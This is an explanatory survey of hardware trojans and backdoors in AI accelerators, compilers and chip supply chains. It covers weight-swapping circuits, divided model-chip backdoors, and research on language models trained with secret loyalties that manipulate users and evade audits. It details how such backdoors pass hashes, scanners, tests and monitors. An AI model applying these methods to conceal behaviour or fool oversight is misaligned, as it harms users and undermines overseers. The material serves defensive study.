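# Hidden goals in AI hardware and the difficulty of securing the physical layer

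## What an AI system takes on trust from its hardware

Hardware security for artificial intelligence is the study of how someone could tamper with the physical machines that run AI models, and how the machines' owners could find out. An AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer calculates with it, so the answer a user gets depends on chips, memory and low-level code as well as on the file. In most work on AI safety, researchers examine the file, or the text that goes in and comes out, and assume that the machine does the arithmetic the file calls for.

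Chip researchers have long questioned how far hardware can be trusted. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers by how much of the machine an owner can still trust. In the mildest case, an attacker can reach only the memory and wiring outside the chip. In a worse case, the attacker can measure or disturb the chip itself. In the worst case, someone altered the chip's design or manufacture, so it has differed from what its designer intended since it was made.

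### A stop sign and a sticker

When a car recognises a traffic sign, the camera image enters its model as numbers. The model multiplies them by its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in the model file, and adds up the products. The results are activations, intermediate numbers that exist only while the model handles that image. They are the input to the next round of multiplication. The last round produces a score for each kind of sign, and the model outputs the sign with the highest score. A large language model works in much the same way on a far larger scale, but it scores possible next pieces of text.

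Suppose the car reads stop signs correctly, except that it reads "right of way" when the sign carries a certain sticker. The sticker is the trigger and the wrong reading is the payload. Together they make a backdoor, a secretly planted behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Attackers in the research literature usually plant backdoors in the weights, for instance by adding doctored images to the training data.

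*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor inserted through an accelerator, a chip built to do a neural network's arithmetic quickly. A circuit added to the chip swaps a few of the model's weights as they stream in, while the file on disk stays unchanged. With the swapped weights, a car misreads a road sign when a particular sticker is in view. Such a malicious change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware trojan. The trojan is triggered when the target model's weights pass through the circuit, and its payload is the swap. The sticker and the misreading are the trigger and payload of the backdoor that the swapped weights create.

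A model's output can be written as f(x; h), where x is the input and h is the hardware. This notation follows *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), which adds a subscript θ for the weights. Even machines that nobody has tampered with give slightly different results, although textbooks leave h out on the assumption that any working machine gives the same one. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. When Möller and colleagues had two types of Nvidia chip compute a quantity whose true value is 1, one returned 0.99999994 and the other 0.99999905. The same model file therefore computes a slightly different function on each device.

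For Möller and colleagues, h ranges over honest devices. It can just as well stand for a dishonest one. If h is the chip as designed and h′ is the same chip with a trojan, the attacker wants

f(x; h′) ≈ f(x; h) for nearly every input x, and f(x; h′) ≠ f(x; h) when x contains the trigger.

The weights θ are the same on both sides, so nobody can tell h from h′ by studying θ.

### One request, layer by layer

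When a user types a question to a language model in a data centre, the operator has already downloaded a weights file, a tokenizer (a program that cuts text into numbered pieces) and perhaps an adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the main ones). This top layer is ordinary software and carries the usual risks. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights, a doctored tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split, and a model repository can include code that runs when the model is loaded.

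The next layer is the compiler, which translates the model from a general description into instructions for one kind of chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a malicious compiler that adds a backdoor during this translation. An inspector who checks the training data, architecture and weights finds nothing, because the backdoor does not exist until compilation. In the compiled model, the backdoor worked every time and did not affect behavior on clean inputs. An attack can also work through an honest compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models that magnify the tiny rounding differences such a compiler introduces when it rearranges arithmetic for speed. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor scanners did not flag the models. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers,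 the trigger succeeded every time.

The compiled program reaches the accelerator through a driver, the software on the host computer that sends it work and collects the results. An attacker who fully controls the host can access the data there and, as Lee and colleagues point out, does not need a sophisticated attack on the accelerator.

Firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a device from within, sits below the driver. *FAARM* (2025), a proposal for checking the firmware of Mali graphics chips, describes an earlier attack in which an intruder who already controls the driver loads malicious firmware through the normal interface. That firmware can copy data out of protected memory or quietly alter an AI model's results.

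A model's weights are stored in memory, and the accelerator reads them repeatedly as it runs. An attacker can change a weight there without touching the file it came from. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which flipping a single bit, from 0 to 1 or back, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Any user would notice that kind of sabotage, and it is easier than steering a model toward a chosen answer. An attacker who can probe the wiring between the memory and the chip can also read and modify the traffic, though Lee and colleagues note that stacking the memory inside the same package as the processor prevents this. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack that recovered entire models from unencrypted traffic between the host and the accelerator.

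An AI system relies on an accelerator to do its multiplications. In *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), the things worth stealing from a language-model chip include the weights, the cache that holds the user's prompt and its context, and the microcode and scheduling rules that run the chip. The paper's threat model also includes trojans that target the weights, the intermediate data and the control logic. Such a trojan could leak any of this, flip bits, or rewire gates so that the chip computes wrong results.

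The driver returns the scores to the software, which picks the next piece of text and repeats the process, often hundreds of times for one answer. The scores include no record of how the chip computed them, and the software continues as long as they look plausible.

### Who handles a chip before it runs a model

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. Nvidia designs chips and relies on partner foundries to manufacture them, according to the University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2025). In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain that design firms cannot gather the capital and process knowledge an advanced foundry needs. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) traces the supply chain from suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks through design houses and fabrication plants to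 assembly, packaging and testing. A server builder then fits the chip to a board, and an operator runs it.

| Who | What they contribute | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The circuit description | Anything in the design, so that the official version of the chip contains the trojan |
| Supplier of circuit blocks | Ready-made parts, up to a whole accelerator core | Logic inside a block whose internals the buyer may not know |
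| Design-tool maker | Software that turns the description into gates and a layout, and checks the result | Gates added in translation; checks that pass when they should fail |
| Foundry | Masks and finished silicon | Individual logic cells, wiring, or the chemical treatment of transistors |
| Packager and tester | The sealed chip and its test results | Which piece of silicon goes into the package; the test record |
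| Server builder | Boards, memory, installed firmware | Firmware, substituted or counterfeit parts |
| Operator | The running machine | Drivers, firmware updates, power and clock supply, access to the wiring |

An interceptor could also change files as they pass between these parties. Warnecke and colleagues observe that one rogue participant is often enough for a trojan to succeed. Dorschel and colleagues note that one foundry employee with access to the layout files could swap a logic cell for another from the same library, and the normal production line would manufacture the altered design. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on hiding parts of a chip's design from the people who make it, assumes that any party in the chain may be malicious.

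Design-tool makers are the least familiar of the parties an AI system has to trust. Modern chips contain billions of transistors, so engineers don't draw them by hand. They write a description in a programming-like language, and a series of tools converts it into logic gates, arranges the gates and checks that each version matches the one before. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) examined each stage in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*. A compromised synthesis tool could insert hidden logic, a compromised verification tool could let it through, and a tool that adds test circuitry could leave a concealed access port. They count 717 possible attacks and rate 60 of them highly feasible. The attacks they carried out on open-source tools were cruder. One leaked a design, one fed the tools empty or false files, and one inserted malformed gates. None produced a working trojan in an AI chip, so the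 list of 717 shows only where someone might try to insert one.

A defender's options depend on which party is dishonest. If the foundry inserts a trojan, the designer can detect it by comparing the chip with the intended layout. This comparison fails if the designer or a block supplier inserted the trojan, because the layout already contains it and the chip will match. Warnecke and colleagues assume this second case for their attack and point out that no trojan-free circuit then exists to compare with. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest design and a limited attacker at or near the foundry, because they see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control of fabrication.

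The attacker also has a serious timing problem. Companies design and build accelerators before the models that will run on them exist, and the chip and the model usually come from different firms. A foundry engineer in 2026 can't know the weights of a model that will be trained in 2028. Warnecke and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who first gets a programmable circuit into the chip during design or manufacture, and later reaches the device in the field, extracts the model and loads the replacement weights. They concede that this takes significant capabilities, which they think nation-states and multinational corporations have.

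### What the software-level safeguards check

Trust in a model today rests mainly on five kinds of software safeguards. They inspect the model file, its inputs and outputs, or its activations, and all five depend on the hardware computing correctly. This dependence weakens each safeguard to a different degree.

The simplest check is a file hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Together with a digital signature, it lets an operator confirm that the weights on disk are the ones the developer released. But the hash depends only on the weights θ, not on the hardware h, so a trojan that swaps weights inside the accelerator leaves it unchanged.

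Backdoor scanners look for signs of a planted trigger, such as a suspiciously short path from one output class to another or odd statistics in a model's predictions. They evaluate f(x; h₀), where h₀ is the machine the scanner runs on. If the model later runs on different hardware or in a different compiled form, the scan evaluated a different function from the one in use. Chen and colleagues showed this with their four scanners, without tampering with any hardware.

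Behavioural tests put questions to the model and judge the answers. An operator can run them on the deployed machine, so they measure f(x; h′), trojan included. But a tester tries only some thousands of inputs, and an attacker picks a trigger that won't be among them. Clifford and colleagues designed an image trigger with 300 bits of entropy, so someone guessing it would need to get 300 yes-or-no choices right. Lee and colleagues note that a trojan can also evade a chip factory's functional tests by activating only rarely.

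Activation inspection examines the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. One common method uses a small classifier, called a probe, to flag patterns in those numbers that are associated with hidden behaviour. In output monitoring, a second model or a person checks only the model's answers for signs of trouble.

Warnecke and colleagues argue that their trojan escapes all backdoor defences because it is observable only inside the accelerator. They are clearly right about defences that examine the model file, but the claim seems too strong for those that examine activations and outputs. Swapped weights change both, and if the accelerator reports them accurately, a monitor on a separate, sound machine can look for those changes. But the monitor doesn't have f(x; h), the answer an untampered chip would have given, and without it a wrong answer caused by a trojan looks like any other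 model mistake. A more sophisticated trojan could also falsify the activations it reports. The claim that software cannot fully protect against tampered hardware therefore holds up, although some software checks can still catch the consequences if the trigger happens to fire while they are running.

### Thompson's argument

The shared assumption is an instance of an older problem. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He credits the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier system, Multics, and develops it in three stages.

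Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with a program that prints its own complete source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra text and will print that too.

The second stage concerns the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so programmers have to compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's example is adding a symbol for the vertical tab character. The programmer must first write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it. The programmer can then remove the number from the source, because the compiled program already contains it and will pass it on to every later version. The number is then missing from the source that people read but still present in the program they run.

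In the third stage, Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted a password of his choosing in addition to the real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then compile once, install the result and delete both alterations from the source. From then on, the compiler produced a login program that accepted his password, even though the source code for both programs was clean.

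His moral was blunt: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading the source does not help, since the source is innocent. (Programmers have since found a partial reply, which compares builds from independent compilers.)

Thompson said he could have picked on any program that handles other programs, including hardware microcode, the built-in instructions that direct a processor's circuits. He argued that the lower the level, the harder such a bug is to find. This is because every check is itself a computation that relies on the layers below it. Someone who distrusts a compiler can examine the machine code it produces, but only with a tool that runs on a processor. If they distrust that tool and write a new one, the same processor runs it too. Checking the processor itself requires examining the physical chip or using a second machine.

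Chip design is open to an attack with the same structure as Thompson's. Synthesis tools translate a readable description of a chip into logic gates, much as a compiler translates source code into machine code. Hashmat and colleagues show that tampered software could alter the design during that translation while leaving the engineers' own description unchanged. Clifford and colleagues open their paper on machine-learning compilers with Thompson's result and conclude that securing a model requires a known origin at every stage, including the hardware specification.

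The analogy fails in two ways. Thompson's compiler copied its own corruption into each new version, whereas a tampered chip does not build the next chip, so an attacker normally has to tamper again with every generation. Thompson also knew exactly what the login program looked like, while the maker of an accelerator can't see in advance the models the chip will run, which is the timing problem again. His argument proves that checking the upper layers can't rule out corruption in a lower one, but only experiments can show how hard that corruption is to achieve.

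### Three things "hidden goal" may mean

People who worry about tampered AI hardware sometimes speak of hidden goals in the chip. The phrase covers three quite different things.

The weakest kind of hidden goal, in the loose sense of the term, is a fixed response to a trigger. The car with the sticker has one, since a set condition produces a set result without anything resembling a purpose. A stronger kind is a lasting bias on a subject, as when a language model favours one company whenever that company comes up, however the user phrases the question. The strongest is an aim that a system's behaviour serves across many situations, by means that vary with the situation. An example would be a coding assistant that weakened security in one project, gave slanted advice in another and concealed both, all to benefit the same party. In the stricter usage, only this last kind counts as a hidden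 goal. "Implanted behaviour" covers anything that someone deliberately put into a system without its owner's knowledge.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, draw a similar scale for behaviour trained into weights. It runs from a fixed-trigger backdoor, through a "narrow secret loyalty", to a general one, each set off by a wider range of circumstances than the last. They trained language models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that suited that politician. This behaviour falls between a fixed response and a leaning. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques detected nothing when they did not know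 which politician to ask about. When they did know, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much more training general behaviour needs. A fixed-trigger backdoor, trained under matched conditions, worked almost every time after fewer than a thousand examples. The loyalty took far longer to train, which Lamerton and Roger attribute to the complexity of the payload. An accelerator chip cannot hold a whole large model at once, and the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built has space for only a few replacement weights. If subtler behaviour needs more changes, a circuit that small is much better suited to a fixed response than to an aim, unless the aim is already in the weights and the chip only switches it on.

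Lamerton and Roger found that a monitor reading the training data could pick out the examples poisoned to instil a hidden loyalty, though less precisely when those examples were rarer. This was the one check that worked well against the loyalty. Hardware could make it ineffective, because a behaviour that enters through the chip leaves no examples in the model's training data.

All of this concerns weights, and success with weights does not automatically carry over to silicon. The question for each hardware attack is whether it produced a fixed response, a leaning or an aim.

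## Malicious circuits that replace a model's weights as it runs

A deployed AI system can have a backdoor even when its model file is exactly what the developer released, if the whole backdoor is in the accelerator. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) was among the first papers to propose this. In its scenario, a company designs a chip around one finished neural network, perhaps with the weights wired permanently into the circuits, and sends the design to an outside factory. The design gives the factory everything an attacker there needs to know about the network. The attacker picks one input image and works out which numbers the network will compute for it at some layer. They then add a circuit that recognises those numbers and, without changing the weights, alters the outputs of a few neurons (the units that make up a layer) just enough to change the final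 answer.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack had to alter only about two of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, on average, to make the network misread the chosen image. Forcing one particular wrong digit took about 23. The network's answers on the ordinary test images did not change. However, Clements and Lao only simulated the attack and did not build a circuit. Their trojan also responded only to a single prepared image, so it could not have recognised a sticker on an arbitrary stop sign.

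The attacker also has to know the model when the chip is made. That assumption is reasonable for a chip with fixed weights, but most accelerators run whatever model the buyer loads later.

### A trojan that waits for its model

Warnecke and colleagues designed their trojan for accelerators of this general kind. In the first version of their paper, they explain that an attacker cannot get around the timing problem by hiding a complete altered model in the chip, because recent models can have billions of weights and anyone looking over the chip's design would notice the storage for them. They instead add a small circuit with empty memory and a way to fill it once the chip is in use.

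The attack has four stages. In the first, someone with access to the accelerator's design adds circuitry that can store a few replacement weights, recognise where they belong and put them there. The memory is still empty when the chip is finished, so the chip computes every model correctly and a factory test finds no wrong answers.

The second stage begins when the chip is inside a product and running a model. The attacker obtains a copy of the model, for example by extracting it from a device, and calculates on an ordinary computer which weights to change and what values to give them. The attacker doesn't need the model's training data to do this.

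In the third stage, the attacker converts the replacement weights to the chip's number format and loads them into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that, in a car, this could be done through an over-the-air update, a dishonest workshop or a break-in at night. An attacker could plant the trojan in every car of a model line but load the replacement weights into only a few chosen cars.

The fourth stage is normal use. The software sends the accelerator the original weights piece by piece, and the accelerator has no information about which model or layer a piece belongs to. In the version Warnecke and colleagues built, the trojan compares the memory address of each incoming piece with a short stored list. When an address matches, the trojan writes its own values into the chip's internal buffer in place of the original ones. The chip then performs the multiplication correctly, but with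 the substituted values.

If θ stands for the original weights and δ for the changes, the effect is

f(x, θ; h′) = f(x, θ + δ; h).

The trojaned chip h′ running the clean model gives the same answers as an honest chip h running a backdoored one.

### Keeping the number of changed weights small

The trojan has room for only a few replacement weights, so the attacker needs a backdoor that changes as few as possible. Earlier methods of making backdoors had no reason to economise, and they often changed more than a thousand weights. Warnecke and colleagues look for what they call a minimal backdoor. They search for the list of changes δ, one entry per weight and nearly all of them zero, that makes this quantity smallest:

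Σₓ [ ℓ(f(x, θ + δ), "stop") + ℓ(f(x + T, θ + δ), "right of way") ] + λ‖δ‖ₚ

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of stop signs. T is the trigger pattern, and x + T is the same photograph with the trigger added. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired one. The first loss keeps the model classifying plain stop signs as "stop", and the second pushes it to classify marked ones as "right of way". The final term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the changes. The attacker sets λ to control how much the penalty counts. A higher λ gives fewer changes but a less reliable backdoor.

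The value of p determines how the formula measures size. With p = 0, the penalty counts the weights that change. This gives the shortest lists, but the few changes are large, which is a problem because accelerators usually store weights as small whole numbers, 8 bits each in this experiment. The conversion, known as quantisation, divides the range between the lowest and highest weight into equal steps and rounds each weight to one of them. A single very large weight widens the range, which moves nearly every other weight to a different step. The attacker would then have to replace almost all of them.

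With p = 1, the penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. This discourages large changes and pushes small, unhelpful ones to zero. With p = 2, small changes add almost nothing to the penalty, so more of them remain. The table shows how many weights Warnecke and colleagues had to change for the trigger to work on 90% of images.

| Share of image covered by trigger | Earlier method, no penalty | p = 0, before quantisation | p = 0, after quantisation | p = 1 | p = 2 |
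|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| 4% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 12 |

A bigger trigger makes the attacker's job much easier, but a person is more likely to notice it on a real sign. To shorten the list of weight changes further, Warnecke and colleagues changed only the network's last layer and designed the trigger to excite one neuron that feeds into that layer. They then added the changes back one at a time, largest first, and stopped once the backdoor worked well enough.

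The method also worked on a face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its last layer, where five changes were enough with p = 1. It did less well on three other traffic-sign networks, which needed between 499 and 654 changes with a trigger covering 2.25% of the image. The size of a minimal backdoor therefore depends heavily on the network and the trigger, so an attacker who builds the circuit before the model exists has to guess how much memory the backdoor will need.

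### The traffic-sign experiment

Warnecke and colleagues tested the complete attack on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, a chip maker now owned by AMD. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture by loading a new configuration file. Xilinx distributes the design in encrypted form, but known weaknesses in the encryption standard make it feasible to recover the design, modify it and encrypt it again.

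The researchers attacked a network trained on a public set of German traffic signs. To prepare the backdoor, they photographed 30 stop signs in their city. The trigger was a square covering 6.25% of the image. In software, changing seven weights had been enough for a 90% success rate, but quantisation made the backdoor less reliable, so they changed more. With 30 changed weights, the chip classified 78.15% of the marked stop signs as "right of way". The rate rose to about 83% with 40 changed weights and did not improve with up to 100.

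The backdoored network classified about 94% of unmarked signs correctly. The clean network scored 94.49% on the same chip and 97.43% before quantisation. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from quantisation, an ordinary engineering step whose effect the owner would expect, and the small further loss from the backdoor would be hard to notice. The trojan increased the size of the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and added no clock cycles to the running time.

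Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that is their share of the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer, the only layer changed. The whole network has millions of weights, so the real share is much smaller. The researchers also call the backdoor reliable, which seems generous for an attack that fails on about one marked sign in five. They tested it on a set of images, without a car or camera. A car sees the same sign in many successive frames, which could help or hurt the attacker, depending on how the car combines its readings.

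What the experiment produced is a fixed response to a trigger, with no effect on anything else the car does.

### Why the file hash and the scan both pass

Even if the car's maker checks the model as carefully as current tools allow, the file on disk and the copy in the car's main memory both pass a hash check, because the circuit swaps the weights only as they enter the accelerator's own buffer. The altered weights exist only inside the chip, and no program outside it normally reads them back.

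A backdoor scanner also misses the attack. It examines θ and correctly reports that the model is clean, because the suspicious shortcut between two classes exists only in the network with weights θ + δ. An accuracy test on the car's own hardware does run the altered network, but the measured accuracy is about 94%, which the maker expects from a quantised model.

Warnecke and colleagues concede that an owner could detect the swap by running the same quantised model in software on a separate machine and comparing many of its outputs with the accelerator's. A difference would show that something was wrong, although it would not reveal the trigger. Detection may be easier than they suggest, because most of the changed weights feed the score for "right of way". That score could shift a little on ordinary images even when the final answer stays the same, so comparing raw scores might expose the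 trojan without anyone showing the car a marked sign.

The owner could also shuffle the order in which weights reach the accelerator. The trojan finds its targets by position, so it would then replace the wrong weights. Neither measure locates the circuit itself, which is harder and requires inspecting the chip.

### What the attacker has to arrange

The attack requires access to the accelerator's design before manufacture, to the trained model, and to the device in use. Warnecke and colleagues point out that different people could handle these stages without knowing much about one another's work. A supplier could insert the empty circuit years before anyone decided what to use it for. Still, one organisation has to make the stages fit together, which takes effort. Before the researchers could specify which weights the trojan should replace, they had to work out an undocumented file format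 and then the order in which the weights sit in memory.

An attacker with the third kind of access, who can get into a particular car and load data into one of its chips, could probably do something simpler, such as replacing the model file. The hardware route makes sense mainly when the owner guards that file well, for example with signatures that the car verifies each time it starts. It also leaves less evidence, because investigators who examined the car after a crash would find the genuine model, which would read the sign correctly on any other machine.

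The experiment leaves part of this third stage untested. In *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind the work, Konrad Rieck names fitting the backdoor into the chip and configuring it from outside as the two main difficulties. The team solved the first. For the second, they loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's configuration file. An ordinary chip with fixed circuits has no such file, so it would need a hidden programming channel, which they describe but did not build. They also acknowledge that an attacker who can rewrite an FPGA's configuration in the field could add the whole trojan at that point, without first corrupting the supply chain.

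Model updates are another difficulty for the attacker. Warnecke and colleagues trained their networks for 20 more rounds, as an owner might before a software update, and the backdoor kept a high success rate. If the owner switched to a completely new network, the stored addresses and values would no longer fit it, and the attacker would have to repeat the second and third stages.

### Malicious logic from an accelerator generator

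Some accelerators are built for a particular model. FINN, an open-source compiler, takes a trained and quantised network and generates an FPGA accelerator for it, with separate circuits for each layer. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) modifies this compiler so that it adds a trojan to the accelerators it produces. The attacker is a dishonest developer, or anyone else who controls part of the compiler's software, and doesn't need the training data, the model or physical access to the finished device.

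The trojan sits in the circuits of the final layer and changes the scores just before the accelerator picks the highest one, without altering the weights. The trigger is a counter that advances with every image. In periodic mode, the payload acts on every Nth image. In persistent mode, it acts on the Nth image and every image after it. The payload can add a large number to the score of one class, subtract a large number from it, or swap the scores of two classes.

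Ahmed and colleagues set N to 5 and ran all six combinations on a real FPGA board, using one network that reads handwritten digits and another that recognises objects in small photographs. Both networks sort images into ten classes. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Payload | Trigger | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to one score | Every 5th image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
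| Add to one score | From the 5th image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every 5th image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | From the 5th image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one score | Every 5th image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtract from one score | From the 5th image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The accuracy losses follow almost directly from the trojan's design. An accelerator that always gives the same answer is right about one time in ten, and one that always swaps two of the ten classes loses nearly a fifth of its correct answers. Speed hardly changed, and power use changed by about a hundredth of a watt. The trojan took up more room than the one in the Xilinx accelerator, increasing the number of logic cells by up to 6.71% in the digit network and up to 2.50% in the larger photograph network.

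FINN's own checks missed the trojan. The compiler can simulate the accelerator at several steps and compare its output with a reference result, but each check supports only one input and resets the design, so the counter never reaches five. The obvious fix is to run a long series of images without a reset, and any owner who measured the finished board's accuracy would spot most of these versions immediately. Ahmed and colleagues reply that an attacker could choose a much larger N or a weaker payload. Most testing would end before a counter set to ten million reached its limit.

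This is better described as delayed sabotage than as a usable backdoor, because the attacker doesn't choose which image gets the wrong answer. The payload hits whichever image is being processed when the counter reaches its limit. Ahmed and colleagues leave input-dependent triggers to future work. *FINN-Tro* is valuable mostly as evidence that one tampered program in the toolchain can corrupt every accelerator it generates, and that all of them will pass the standard checks.

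In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues calculated which weights in a small image classifier most affect its answers, then built six trojans that tamper with those weights so that accuracy falls gradually. On an FPGA, accuracy fell to as low as 15.2%, with about 0.3% more logic. A gradual decline could be mistaken for device wear or changing conditions, at least for a while.

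### From small classifiers to data-centre chips

Researchers have built these circuits only on FPGAs, and have attacked only image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Warnecke and colleagues say their attack carries over easily to chips with fixed circuits, and mention Google's TPU, a data-centre accelerator, because its architecture resembles that of the Xilinx design, but they did not test this. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) studies a related attack on custom chips for small devices. It explicitly excludes commercial GPUs, and notes that nobody has observed widespread incidents on deep-learning accelerators.

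The same basic mechanism should work on data-centre chips, which also fetch weights from memory in pieces and multiply them in internal buffers. A trojan of a few hundred logic cells would be far harder to notice among their billions of transistors than on a small FPGA. One of the attacker's three kinds of access also becomes easier to get, because anyone can download an open-weight language model instead of extracting it from a device.

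Finding the right weights would be harder in a data centre than in the experiment, where the Xilinx accelerator ran one fixed model whose weights stayed at known addresses. Data centre operators usually divide a large model among several chips, and the serving software may place the weights differently each time it starts, so a trojan that relies on addresses would lose its targets. It could search for the weight values instead, but this takes more circuitry, and operators often convert the same model to different number formats, which changes the stored values. The attacker would also need a way to load the replacement weights into a machine inside a guarded building, probably through a firmware update or another remote channel.

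The payload needed to damage some language models can be very small. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* confirms that a handful of individual weights are critical in two OLMo models.

However, the same 2026 paper found that removing the largest weights from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm. Damaging a model is also much easier than making it give an answer the attacker chose.

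The best guide to whether such a circuit could make a model give chosen answers is work on editing weights in software. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant backdoors in other language models by rewriting their weights directly. The backdoors worked 99.2% of the time on average, and in 17 of 18 runs the edits ended up in the final layer, as in the traffic-sign attack. Some edits spread across a whole block of weights, far too many for a short replacement list, while others changed a single neuron. A neuron in a large language model has thousands of weights attached to it, so replacing them would take more than 30 numbers, but the list could fit in some kilobytes of memory. A fixed response in a large model therefore looks possible in principle, though nobody has shown it with a circuit that swaps weights.

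A malicious circuit needs a larger payload to control a language model than to control an image classifier, because a classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a language model has to produce a whole passage that makes sense and suits the user's question. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, found that a payload held entirely in hardware was too large for the small chips they studied, so they moved most of it into the model's own weights.

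## Backdoors divided between the model and the chip

An attacker who can alter both a model and the chip that will run it does not have to fit a whole backdoor into either one. Each can hold a part that does nothing wrong by itself. Let θ′ stand for the edited weights, with θ, h and h′ as before. The attacker wants two statements to hold:

f(x, θ′; h) ≈ f(x, θ; h) for every input x, including inputs that contain the trigger;

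f(x, φ; h′) ≈ f(x, φ; h) for every input x and any other model φ.

The edited model behaves normally on an unaltered chip, and the altered chip behaves normally with other models. Only the edited model running on the altered chip, f(x, θ′; h′), gives the attacker's answer when the input x contains the trigger.

A divided backdoor is harder to scan for than an ordinary one. Anyone who finds an ordinary backdoor's trigger can confirm it on any machine, but a scanner could try a divided backdoor's exact trigger on θ′ and still get a good answer.

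### An early version with a second network inside the first

In *Hu-Fu*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) hid a small malicious network inside a larger benign one. They trained a subset of an image classifier's weights to give wrong answers, then froze that subset and trained the remaining weights until the full network was accurate again. A trojan in the accelerator could leave the remaining weights out of the sums, so that only the malicious subset affected the output.

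On a set of small photographs, the full network scored 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for the original. With the trojan switched on, it mistook aeroplanes for cars and cars for aeroplanes 92.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a face-recognition network to misidentify a stranger as someone it had been trained to recognise, which could let an intruder into a building. The attacks needed no visual trigger, such as a sticker, because the trojan controlled when the network's behaviour changed.

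The weakness is that the model file contained the entire malicious behaviour, so anyone who dropped the same weights in software would have reproduced it. The behaviour also took up much of the network, using five of the nine weights in each small filter in one version.

### HAMLOCK

Amgain and colleagues presented HAMLOCK at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. In their attack, the model detects the trigger and the chip produces the wrong answer. The attacker is a manufacturer who receives a customer's model and puts it on a custom chip. The customer may have downloaded a model that the attacker had already edited, or trained a clean one and trusted the manufacturer not to alter it.

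In the simplest version, the attacker edits one neuron in the network's first layer. They set its weights to zero for every pixel outside the small patch where the trigger will appear, so the rest of the image cannot affect the neuron. They then match the signs of the remaining weights to the trigger's pixels, which makes the neuron's output as high as possible when the trigger is present. A constant offset keeps the output below a threshold for ordinary images.

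A computer usually stores such a number as a sign bit, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a string of digits. If the threshold is zero, the trojan needs to read only the sign bit to detect the trigger. A second circuit then adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class. A stealthier version uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. It compares the exponent of each with a threshold and acts only if all three are unusually large.

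Amgain and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoored model, but none of its neurons separated marked images cleanly from unmarked ones. The attacker therefore has to edit the model to suit the circuit. The researchers tested the resulting attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and large photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet), using a three-by-three-pixel square as the trigger.

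| Images | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Success without the trojan | Largest loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.4 points |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 0–0.2% | 1.0 points |
| Small photographs | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 0.5–0.6% | 1.8 points |
| Large photographs | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 0.1% | 2.8 points |

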